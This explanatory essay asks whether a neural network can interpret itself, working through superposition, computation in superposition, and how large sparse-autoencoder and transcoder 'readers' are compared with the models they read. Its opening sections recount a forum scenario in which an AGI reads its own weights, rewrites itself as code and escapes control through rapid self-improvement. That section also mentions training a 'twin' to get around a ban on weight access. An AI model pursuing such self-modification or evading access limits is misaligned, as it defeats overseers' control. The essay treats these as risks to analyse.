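# Can a Neural Network Interpret Itself? Superposition, the Size of the Reader, and Partial Self-Interpretation

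## The question and the argument behind it

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes that procedure down. Engineers choose an architecture and a training method, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The engineers cannot tell why the network works simply by reading those numbers. Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this interpretation, which raises the question of whether a network could interpret itself.

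In 2023, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong doubted that a neural network could interpret itself. Responding to the post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (__RicG__, 2023), the commenter wrote that large networks seem to "simulate" a larger network to represent more features. To interpret itself, a network would then have to be larger than it is, and that larger network would need a still larger one to interpret it. Interpreting the network a bit at a time would not help either, the commenter argued, "since only interpreting parts of the network would not be enough".

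### The 2023 exchange

The post was about what would happen if self-interpretation worked. __RicG__ imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI, here a system better than people in most fields) that becomes good at interpretability, studies its own internals, and translates the algorithms that training left in its weights into ordinary program code. It could then improve itself by editing the code, without the supercomputer and long training time that a large network needs. __RicG__ therefore expected a sudden and probably uncontainable rise in ability from a system that had only its weights and "pen and paper", and recommended that no laboratory let an AI look at its own weights or those of any copy of it.

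__RicG__ had posted an earlier version about twelve days before, but took it down when another user warned that it might give people the idea. __RicG__ posted an expanded version when OpenAI published work that seemed to have reached the same idea already. In that work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much older model, responds to. OpenAI described the explanations as imperfect in its summary of the work. __RicG__ thought it was a short step from one network reading another to a network reading itself.

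The answer to the doubt also came from __RicG__, in *All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies*. __RicG__ used "interpretability" to mean reverse engineering a network and writing out the recovered algorithm as code. Networks also seemed somewhat modular, so one could likely interpret them piece by piece. As evidence, __RicG__ cited induction heads (components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and circuits (groups of connected components that carry out one job together). The post had already said it did not assume that everything in the network must be interpretable, since some parts could stay as they were while the AI edited the rest. __RicG__ therefore disputed the need to interpret the whole network but did not dispute the claim about size.

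### What there is to read

An artificial neuron with two inputs might multiply the first by 2 and the second by −1, add the results, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The numbers 2 and −1 are *weights* (also called parameters). Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. This neuron outputs 5 for the inputs 3 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. Those outputs are *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a particular input.

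A layer is many such neurons side by side, and a deep network is a stack of layers. As layers get wider, the number of weights grows much faster than the number of activations. A layer that turns a list of 1,000 numbers into another list of 1,000 has a million weights, one for each pair of input and output numbers, but it produces only 1,000 activations each time it runs.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while the layers between them (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, built from neurons like the one above) process each token separately. After the last layer, the network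 converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

None of these numbers comes with a label. To say what an activation vector means, researchers look for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents. The usual assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the individual activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have the directions W₁, W₂, …, and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, then the activation vector is

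x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another represented royalty.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. It already refers to a larger network than the one under study, which is also where the commenter's doubt begins.

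Activations show what the network did on one input. A reader can examine them in manageable amounts, token by token, but will miss any feature that is absent from every input in the sample. Weights determine what the network would do on every possible input, including those outside the sample. However, they are much more numerous, and a single weight means little until the reader knows what the activations on either side of it represent. The commenter described the weights as being in superposition. Elhage and colleagues use the word for features, which share the dimensions of an activation vector. Weights are involved because they read from and write to those shared dimensions.

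### The argument, step by step

The comment is five sentences long and opens with "I guess", and its author did not offer it as a proof. Turned into an argument, it needs three premises:

1. **Superposition.** A trained network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. It thereby does, approximately, the work of a larger network in which each feature would have a neuron to itself.
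2. **Containment.** To interpret a network, a reader must hold within itself what it reads, and hold it unpacked, with the features apart.
3. **Coverage.** An interpretation must take in the whole network. An account of some of the parts does not count.

Call the network under study the *target*, T, and call the larger network it stands in for T\*. Superposition implies that T\* is larger than T. Containment and coverage together imply that the reader, R, must be at least as large as T\*. So R is larger than T, and no network can be its own reader, since it would have to be larger than itself.

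Applying the same reasoning to R produces a *regress*. R is also a trained network with its own hidden R\*, so it needs a reader larger than R\*. The regress matters to anyone who wants each reader interpreted too. Someone content to have a big network explain a small one can stop after one step, and gives up only on the small network explaining itself.

The superposition premise is the easiest to trace to a source. The commenter's phrasing is close to that of Elhage and colleagues, who hypothesized that networks were "simulating larger networks". They demonstrated superposition only in small networks trained on artificial data, and considered it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

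The commenter never stated the containment premise, but the step from "simulates a larger network" to "would require an even greater network" depends on it. The commenter also didn't specify what "greater" measures, which could be the number of weights, the width of the residual stream, or all the memory and time available to the reader. A reader that must hold everything at once has different requirements from one that can work through the target in stages and write down the results.

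The commenter gave no reason for coverage, but the post suggests one, since an AI that meant to replace all of itself with code would need an account of the whole. Elhage and colleagues have nearly the opposite hope, that people can reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". For this reason they want networks to be decomposable, meaning that one can describe an activation vector through features that each make sense independently of the others.

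### What "interpret" can mean

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At least four different achievements could be called an interpretation of this completion.

One can *describe a state*, for example by saying that at the word "is", the residual stream carries a representation of France and one of capital cities. This is a claim about activations on a single input. Activation Oracles, models that take another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language, give descriptions of this kind. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this amounts to understanding. It regards such an oracle as a learned interface over activations, which may be useful but is not obviously an explanation of the mechanism.

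One can *describe a component*, for example by saying that a certain neuron responds to the names of European countries. Such a description covers many inputs but only one small piece of the network. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons are descriptions of this kind.

One can *predict the effect of an intervention*. If an experimenter replaces the France direction in the residual stream with the Italy direction, will the model answer "Rome"? A description can fail this test, because a neuron may respond reliably to country names and still have no influence on the answer. Such tests are easy to run on a computer. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely in software and its findings can be tested causally.

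Finally, one can *rewrite the network as code*, which is what __RicG__ had in mind. The example in the thread was a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Researchers worked out its roundabout method, and __RicG__ observed that anyone who understood the method could replace the network with about three lines of low-level code. Even in that thread, people disagreed about whether much else that networks do could be reduced in the same way. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a recorded conversation between two researchers, one speaker sets a standard near this end of the range, that understanding a network means knowing what algorithm it is running. On this view, noticing that some part is active when the picture has a dog in it only gives us an explanation made up after the fact.

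A reader needs more information for some of these achievements than for others. Describing a state requires the activations from one run. Rewriting requires everything that affects the output on any input that matters, and it is the only one of the four that inherently requires coverage. A neuron's description can be right or wrong regardless of what the rest of the network is doing.

### What "itself" can mean

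The question is equally vague about what the reader is. In the strictest sense, the reader is *the running network*, so the computation under study also produces the report on it. A model introspects in this sense if, when asked what it is representing at this moment, it answers from that internal state and not from the text already on the page. The reader then has no capacity beyond the target's own, and has to do the reading alongside whatever else it is doing.

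The reader can instead be a *frozen copy* of the network. An experimenter records activations from one run and feeds them into a second run with the same weights. The target then stays fixed while the reader interprets it. The reader can use all its computation on the recording, and the experimenter can repeat the reading any number of times.

*A copy fine-tuned to explain* has been trained further on examples that pair activations with correct descriptions. Its weights start out the same as the target's and then change, so strictly speaking it is a different network of the same size. Commenters on __RicG__'s post discussed how much such differences matter. One asked whether an AI barred from its own weights might train a "twin" on similar data and study that. The reply was that the twin would have different weights and probably different goals, so studying it would be less informative than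 studying the original. A fine-tuned copy is much more similar to the target than a twin is, because it starts from the target's own weights.

The last is *an agent with access to its own weight files*. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run code, open files and keep notes. Tan reports that models such as Claude and Gemini already conduct interpretability research when someone instructs them to, and that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running the experiments to reviewing the results and deciding whether to trust them. If such an agent had the files of the model it runs on, it could study them too. It would not need to hold them in its activations, because they are on disk. It could load one layer, write down what it found and go on to the next.

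If the reader is an agent, its size is also hard to define. A commenter on *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, another LessWrong post, asked whether an AI system would draw the line around itself at the running software, the computers, the whole compute centre, or even the organisation that keeps the machines on. If the notes and the disk belong to the reader, the "pen and paper" in __RicG__'s scenario count towards its size, and the reader is larger than the network whose weights it is studying.

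## How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

The superposition premise rests on an experiment with made-up features, because nobody knows how many features a language model represents. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress their invented features into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then to reconstruct them.

### The toy model

The input is a list of numbers x, one for each feature. A feature is absent (its number is 0) with a fixed probability, its *sparsity*, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

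h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the weight table W are the feature directions W₁, W₂, …, so the first line is a compact form of the sum from the previous section. In the second line, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which is large when h points that way. The network then adds a bias b to each reading, and the ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

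Training penalises the squared difference between each feature's true strength and its rebuilt strength, multiplied by the feature's *importance*, which stands for how much the feature would help with a real task. For example, a feature for floppy ears would have high importance in a network that tells dog breeds apart.

Elhage and colleagues describe x as the activations of a larger network that the small one simulates, so the experiment tests how much of the larger network's state the small one can hold.

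Without the ReLU, the small network can hold only one feature per dimension. It keeps the most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. With two dimensions and five features that were always present, the network again kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did as sparsity increased.

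Two terms in the training penalty explain this. Representing a feature reduces the error on that feature but increases the error on any features whose directions overlap with its own. In the linear network, the increase always outweighs the reduction for features beyond the number of dimensions. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so an overlap that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero adds no error when only one feature is active.

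*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h is read as the first feature being present, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. This fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and both are read as absent. That happens on a fraction p² of inputs, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

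In the same example, how well the features can be recovered depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads them back from h. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by one number and add another, never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Someone who tried only linear decoders could wrongly conclude that the network had hardly stored the features.

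### Five features in two dimensions

Five vectors of length 1 can be spaced 72° apart around a circle. The overlap between any two is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors two steps apart.

If feature 1 alone is active at full strength, it has a reading of 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the other two have readings of −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but it also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69 and eliminates any feature whose real strength is below 0.31.

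Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its readout is 0.62. After the bias is applied, the network's output contains only feature 2, even though features 1 and 3 were the active ones.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 | What remains after the bias and ReLU |
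|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | Feature 1 at 0.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | Features 1 and 2, each at 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Feature 2 at 0.31 |

A better decoder could not recover the active features in the last row from h. W₁ + W₃ points exactly along W₂ and has 0.62 of its length, so h is the same as it would be for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. Neighbouring pairs are decoded correctly, so the error also depends on which features tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues note that features can point in opposite directions with little error if they rarely occur together.

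Packing therefore works only when few features are active at once. If each of the five features is independently active half of the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. That share falls to 8% if each is active 10% of the time, and to about 0.1% if each is active 1% of the time.

Real networks have far more than two dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, and the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But each active feature still adds a small false signal to the reading of every other feature. These false signals typically add up to about 0.1 when 100 features are active, which is tolerable, and to about 1 when 10,000 are active, which is as large as the real signal.

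The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that if a single linear decoder must read every combination of k active features to within a fixed error, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of k. A decoder that searches for a short list of features consistent with h can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to k, if the directions are suitable. The search takes more computation for each vector than linear decoding does.

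### Computing with packed features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. In a second toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of its input features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. The trained network had fewer neurons than features, so the features shared neurons. When one neuron raised the wrong output, another pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

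In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how far such sharing could go. Their task was to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and using a neuron for each would be wasteful if nearly all pairs are absent at any moment.

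In their construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Other features occasionally make some of these neurons fire, but few features are active at once, so the average stays close to the right answer. According to the paper's theorem, when the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, though the abstract gives the larger two-thirds power.

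These growth rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues illustrate how large with the version in which each input feature has its own neuron. Its formula for the number of neurons includes the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The construction proves that computing in superposition is possible but is a poor guide to the size of a practical network.

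Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to compute with F features. An architecture whose weights can be set to output its F input features in any chosen order needs different weights for each of the F! possible orders. The weights must therefore be able to hold log₂(F!) bits, which is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 features and grows roughly as F log F. A layer with N neurons has about N² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N² must grow at least as fast as F log F. A similar count applies to computing a chosen list of pairs.

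N neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of N²/log N features, about as many as their weights can specify, even though the layer can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to this limit. The limit applies to an architecture that must be capable of every task in a large family, and a network specialised for one task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues could use fewer neurons without contradicting the limit because their task, computing all pairs, is always the same.

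*Circuits in Superposition*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extends the idea from single logical operations to whole networks. It describes how to pack many small networks into a large one, provided that only a few are in use on any given input. Together, the small networks can have far more neurons than the large one, but their total number of parameters is limited, again because the large network's weights must have room for the bits that specify every operation.

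The original calculation contained a mistake, since errors grew too quickly from one layer to the next. A corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reaches nearly the same conclusion. If the large network has N neurons per layer, each small one has d, and z of them are active at once, then the number that fit is at most about

N² / (z²d²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The noise comes mainly from the small networks that are not in use. Their weights are still there, so a signal that leaks into them can return to the active ones as noise a layer later. In the construction, the ReLU blocks most of this leakage, and each small network uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons.

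These networks were all designed, and training might produce something different. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. This looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

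Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixing. Under the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily, the network learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature, so the network was using the shared code. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network, but does not always do so.

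### The "larger network"

The commenter's argument assumes that a reader has to hold T\*, the larger network that the target T simulates. The packing formula can be used to estimate how much larger T\* is. If N is 10,000, d is 10 and z is 5, then about 40,000 small networks fit into T, ignoring logarithms and constants. Laid side by side, they have 400,000 neurons per layer, 40 times as many as T. But each small network has only 100 weights per layer, so together they have 4 million weights per layer, while T has 100 million.

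In this example T\* is much wider than T and has far fewer nonzero weights. A fully connected layer of 400,000 neurons would have 160 billion weights, but here nearly all of them are zero and do not need to be written down. Superposition lets a small network simulate a larger one only if the larger one is sparse, a condition Elhage and colleagues included in their hypothesis by describing the simulated networks as "highly sparse".

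T\* also contains no information about T that T's weights lack. If a procedure derives T\* from the weights, anyone with the weights and the procedure can reproduce T\*. Similarly, decompressing a file makes it larger without adding to its contents. The procedure may also need sample texts to identify which features occur, but these add information about texts rather than about T.

T\* contains less than T in one respect: it is an idealisation without interference, so it omits the errors that interference causes. In the pentagon example, T\* would correctly report features 1 and 3, whereas T reports feature 2. Somebody who studied only T\* would therefore predict the wrong output for that input. A complete account of T would have to include its errors.

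The target also never unpacks its own features. A neuron in the next layer computes a dot product between its weights and h. If its weights point along W₃, it responds to feature 3 without needing a list of the other features. Hänni and colleagues use this in their proof for packed inputs. They start with one table of weights that would unpack the features and another that would combine them, then multiply the two in advance. The network contains the product, so it never computes a separate reading for each feature. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, each original table has 10 billion entries, while the product has 100 million.

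The superposition premise is therefore correct if "larger" means more neurons and the larger network is sparse, but wrong if "larger" means more information. As for the containment premise, the target itself uses packed features without unpacking them.

### What is left for a reader that wants words

Training adjusts a later layer's weights to respond correctly to the direction that represents France, but those weights don't need to connect the direction to its name. A reader that produces words has to identify the direction and match it to the word "France".

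In the toy model, W gives the feature directions, but in a real network W is unknown. Shi and colleagues stress that finding W is a different problem from recovering the features' strengths when W is known. Elhage and colleagues give "cat" and "car" as examples of features, and "cat + car" and "cat − car" as mixtures of them. Both pairs of directions can rebuild the same activation vectors exactly, but only "cat" and "car" give a sensible description, so accurate rebuilding does not prove that a reader has found the right features.

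Interference causes more trouble for a reader than for the network. A false reading of 0.1 may make little difference to the next layer, especially if other neurons cancel it out. But a reader must either report the feature or leave it out, so it may report a feature that is absent, or one that is present but unused. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, one can read off whether both features in any given pair are present. A reader could therefore find thousands of such pairs in a network that had never learned to use them.

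The length of the description is a smaller problem, at least for a single state. Suppose that 100 features out of a million are active. Naming each one takes 20 bits and recording its strength takes another 16, so the unpacked description takes 3,600 bits. The packed activation vector, with 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, takes 160,000.

Most of the size is in the dictionary of feature directions the reader needs to produce this description. A million directions with 10,000 numbers each make 10 billion numbers, a hundred times the number of weights in one square layer of the same width. A reader built to find specific features needs only a few of those directions, but one that must detect any feature has to store or compute them all.

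### Evidence for and against the hypothesis

All of this assumes that large language models use superposition, which remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists it among the field's "core hypotheses".

One reason to believe that a network stores more features than it has dimensions is the number of features researchers have found. Adler and Shavit cite work that extracted about twelve million interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who did that work thought they were likely still "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. However, they used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. This method looks for the kind of structure that superposition predicts, so the count is weaker evidence than it appears.

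How models improve as they get wider provides more independent evidence. If interference between features causes most of a model's prediction error, the error should fall in inverse proportion to width, because random directions overlap less in a wider space. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this on openly available language models and found that the error was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But Shi and colleagues point out that a matching rate does not establish that interference is the cause.

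Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are common in language models, but they can occur without superposition. Two features might have directions at right angles, each at 45° to the axes of the same two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45° separates them completely. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues found another cause in networks with enough neurons for every feature. The random weights at the start of training may by chance favor the same neuron for several features, and some common training methods then preserve this overlap. A reader that finds a polysemantic neuron therefore cannot assume that the layer has more features than neurons.

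Some features are also not single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. The hours of the day, for instance, repeat in a cycle, so a circle represents them more naturally than a line. A list of separate directions would break this circle into many pieces, and counting each piece as a feature would make the "larger network" look larger than it is. Shi and colleagues do not say how common these structures are.

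Finally, some of the unpacking may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats an earlier case study using the model's ordinary neurons and obtains similar results. The earlier study used cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained networks that replace a model's MLP layers with a much longer list of features. Individual neurons tend to be harder to interpret than learned features, as the paper acknowledges. But if a small set of neurons is enough to trace how a model arrives at an answer, a reader can do this with the model's existing units and doesn't need a larger network.

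## Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder, and how large it must be

Researchers most often look for a target network's feature directions by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network with a single hidden layer, on the target's activations. The sparse autoencoders built for language models often have more weights than the models themselves, which is the best practical support for the claim that a reader must be larger than its target.

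### How the method works

Researchers run the target on a large collection of text and save the activation vector h at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, for every token. The autoencoder's encoder converts each h into a much longer list z, with one number for each candidate feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from the list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

h ≈ Dz

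Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature, and z gives the strengths. Training has to find D, E and b from the activations alone. Barez and colleagues give the standard loss as

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the sum of the strengths in z, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the autoencoder could assign two hidden units to each axis of h, one for positive values and one for negative, and copy h perfectly without separating any features. With this penalty, the loss is lower when the autoencoder rebuilds each h from a few well-chosen directions.

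Designers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes only in whole steps, which gives the training method no slope to follow. They therefore penalise the sum of the features' strengths instead, which also makes active features weaker than they should be. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping the 50 largest entries of z during training and setting the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of active features directly, using an approximation for the missing slope.

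Older methods search for the best short list z separately for each h. The encoder replaces that search with one multiplication, which is fast enough for large models but may activate more features than necessary.

At this stage a feature is only a direction with an index number. To label it, He and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which it was most active and gave them to the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o described the pattern and rated it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). About 10% of the features they checked had no discernible pattern. The others may be less clear than their ratings suggest, because these passages don't show what a feature does when it is weakly active.

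A stricter test of a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a label and a shuffled set of passages and asked it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested the public labels for Llama Scope features, which they also used to train models that describe activations. Another model predicted each feature's activity from its label, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the true activity, where 1 would be perfect. So the labels are informative but leave much of each feature's behaviour undescribed.

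### The size of a real reader

The language model Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. He and colleagues trained autoencoders of two widths for every layer. The wider ones have 131,072 features, 32 times the width of the stream. E and D each need one weight for every combination of a feature and a stream dimension:

131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million

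That makes 1.07 billion weights for one layer and 34 billion for all 32, ignoring the biases. The narrower set, with 32,768 features per layer, has 8.6 billion weights in total, about as many as the model.

The wide set also requires more computation than the model does. Encoding a token's activations at all 32 layers takes about 17 billion multiplications, roughly twice as many as the model needs to process the token. Decoding adds little, because it uses only about 50 columns of D at each layer.

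An autoencoder describes the state of the network at one point but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A *transcoder* has the same form, except that it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. This shortens the account of a computation, since a feature that stays relevant doesn't have to appear again at every layer, but it requires a separate decoder for each pair of layers. With L layers, a stream of width d and e times as many features per layer as stream dimensions, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

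ed²(L² + 3L) / 2

For Llama-3.1-8B with 131,072 features per layer, this comes to 301 billion.

| Reader for Llama-3.1-8B | Features per layer | Weights | Size relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow autoencoders, all layers | 32,768 | 8.6 billion | 1.1 times |
| Wide autoencoders, one layer | 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 0.13 times |
| Wide autoencoders, all layers | 131,072 | 34 billion | 4.3 times |
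| Cross-layer transcoder (calculated from the formula) | 131,072 | 301 billion | 38 times |

In the largest open release, the readers also have far more parameters in total than the models they read. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and total about 44 billion. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters. That trillion includes several alternative readers for the same place in the same model, with different widths and levels of sparsity, so a single reading of each model would need far fewer. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

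Training a large reader can still take much less compute than training its target. Google DeepMind (2024) trained the first Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, with about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the same model takes about 3,844 hours on one H100, an AI processor.

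These figures fit the commenter's argument well, since the readers that researchers built to separate superposed features were several times larger than their targets. Wider readers also revealed more features. In a study by He and colleagues, a wide autoencoder had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the narrow one was a general feature for historical movements. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture.

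But the designers choose the width, so the resulting size doesn't measure how many features the model has. Some of the 34 billion weights are also redundant, because the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, and the same feature may need an entry in many of the 32 autoencoders. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer readers into multi-layer ones, features from different layers often represented more or less the same concept, and the team had to devise a way to leave out the repeats.

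A researcher who wants to detect only one known concept can train a much smaller linear *probe*, which computes a single dot product with h and needs about 4,096 weights at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. But a probe requires labelled examples and cannot discover a concept that nobody thought to look for.

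### Does the autoencoder need a reader of its own?

The regress continues only if each reader is as hard to interpret as its target. A sparse autoencoder is much easier to interpret than its target, even when it is larger. Each hidden unit computes one dot product, adds a bias and outputs the result if it is high enough. The only later step is the sum that rebuilds h, so units never combine into new features, and one can state exactly what any unit computes without training another network.

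The autoencoder also has little need for superposition in its hidden layer, because it has many more hidden units than h has dimensions and its loss penalizes using many of them at a time. If training succeeds, each hidden unit represents one feature, so no larger network is needed to unpack the autoencoder.

A computer can load the 32 autoencoders one at a time, so that at any moment the reader has 1.07 billion weights loaded, about an eighth as many as the model has.

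Training does not always separate the features. A unit in a narrow autoencoder may respond to the word "bank" in both its financial and its geographical sense. The usual remedy is to train a wider autoencoder on the same target, and the wider one may have separate units for investment banks and river banks. This widening could continue for a long time, but it differs from the regress because each new autoencoder reads the original target, not another autoencoder.

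Whether an autoencoder can ever be wide enough depends on how many features there are to find. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated that number from each feature's share of the total activity in z. The entropy H of these shares measures how evenly the activity is spread, and exp(H) gives the number of "effective features". If 1,000 features have equal shares, the count is 1,000. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the count converged as they made the autoencoder wider.

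This suggests that a finite dictionary can capture most of what a layer represents, but it does not show that the dictionary is complete. If one feature accounts for half of the activity and 999 others share the rest equally, the count is only about 63. Rare features barely affect the count, so it can level off while many of them are still missing from the dictionary. Someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may be looking for one of those missing features.

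The regress might also continue with the labels. The wide Llama Scope set has about 4.2 million entries, far too many for people to label by hand, so language models such as GPT-4o write the labels, and nobody has fully interpreted GPT-4o. But we can check its labels without interpreting it. A language model uses each label to predict when the feature will be active, and we compare the predictions with the autoencoder's output. A wrong label should fail this test whether a person or a network wrote it. The comparison also exposes mistakes by the model making the predictions.

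We can therefore read a sparse autoencoder without a second one, but we still have to test it, because the features it lists may not be the ones the target uses.

### What stays unread

The most direct way to measure what an autoencoder misses is to replace h with its reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts. When He and colleagues did this at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the wider autoencoder, the prediction loss rose by 0.162. In the usual natural-logarithm units, this means the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability, as a geometric average. The later layers had been using something in h that the reconstruction left out or distorted. In the version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the loss rose by only 0.090. He and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to tasks that are less sensitive to such errors.

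The losses are greater when researchers replace more of the model. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which cross-layer transcoders replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer transformer. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two models agree exactly on a given prompt, but only by copying the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and adding a correction at each layer for the remaining error. The corrections have no labels, and the method doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others.

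Two other failures make the reader larger without improving it. The first is *dead* features, which are entries that never or almost never become active. Barez et al. report that these can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned autoencoder. He et al. accepted about 10% as satisfactory, counting any feature inactive over 100,000 tokens as dead, although some of these were probably just rare. The second is duplication, where several entries represent nearly the same concept. In both cases, the autoencoder has found fewer features than it has entries.

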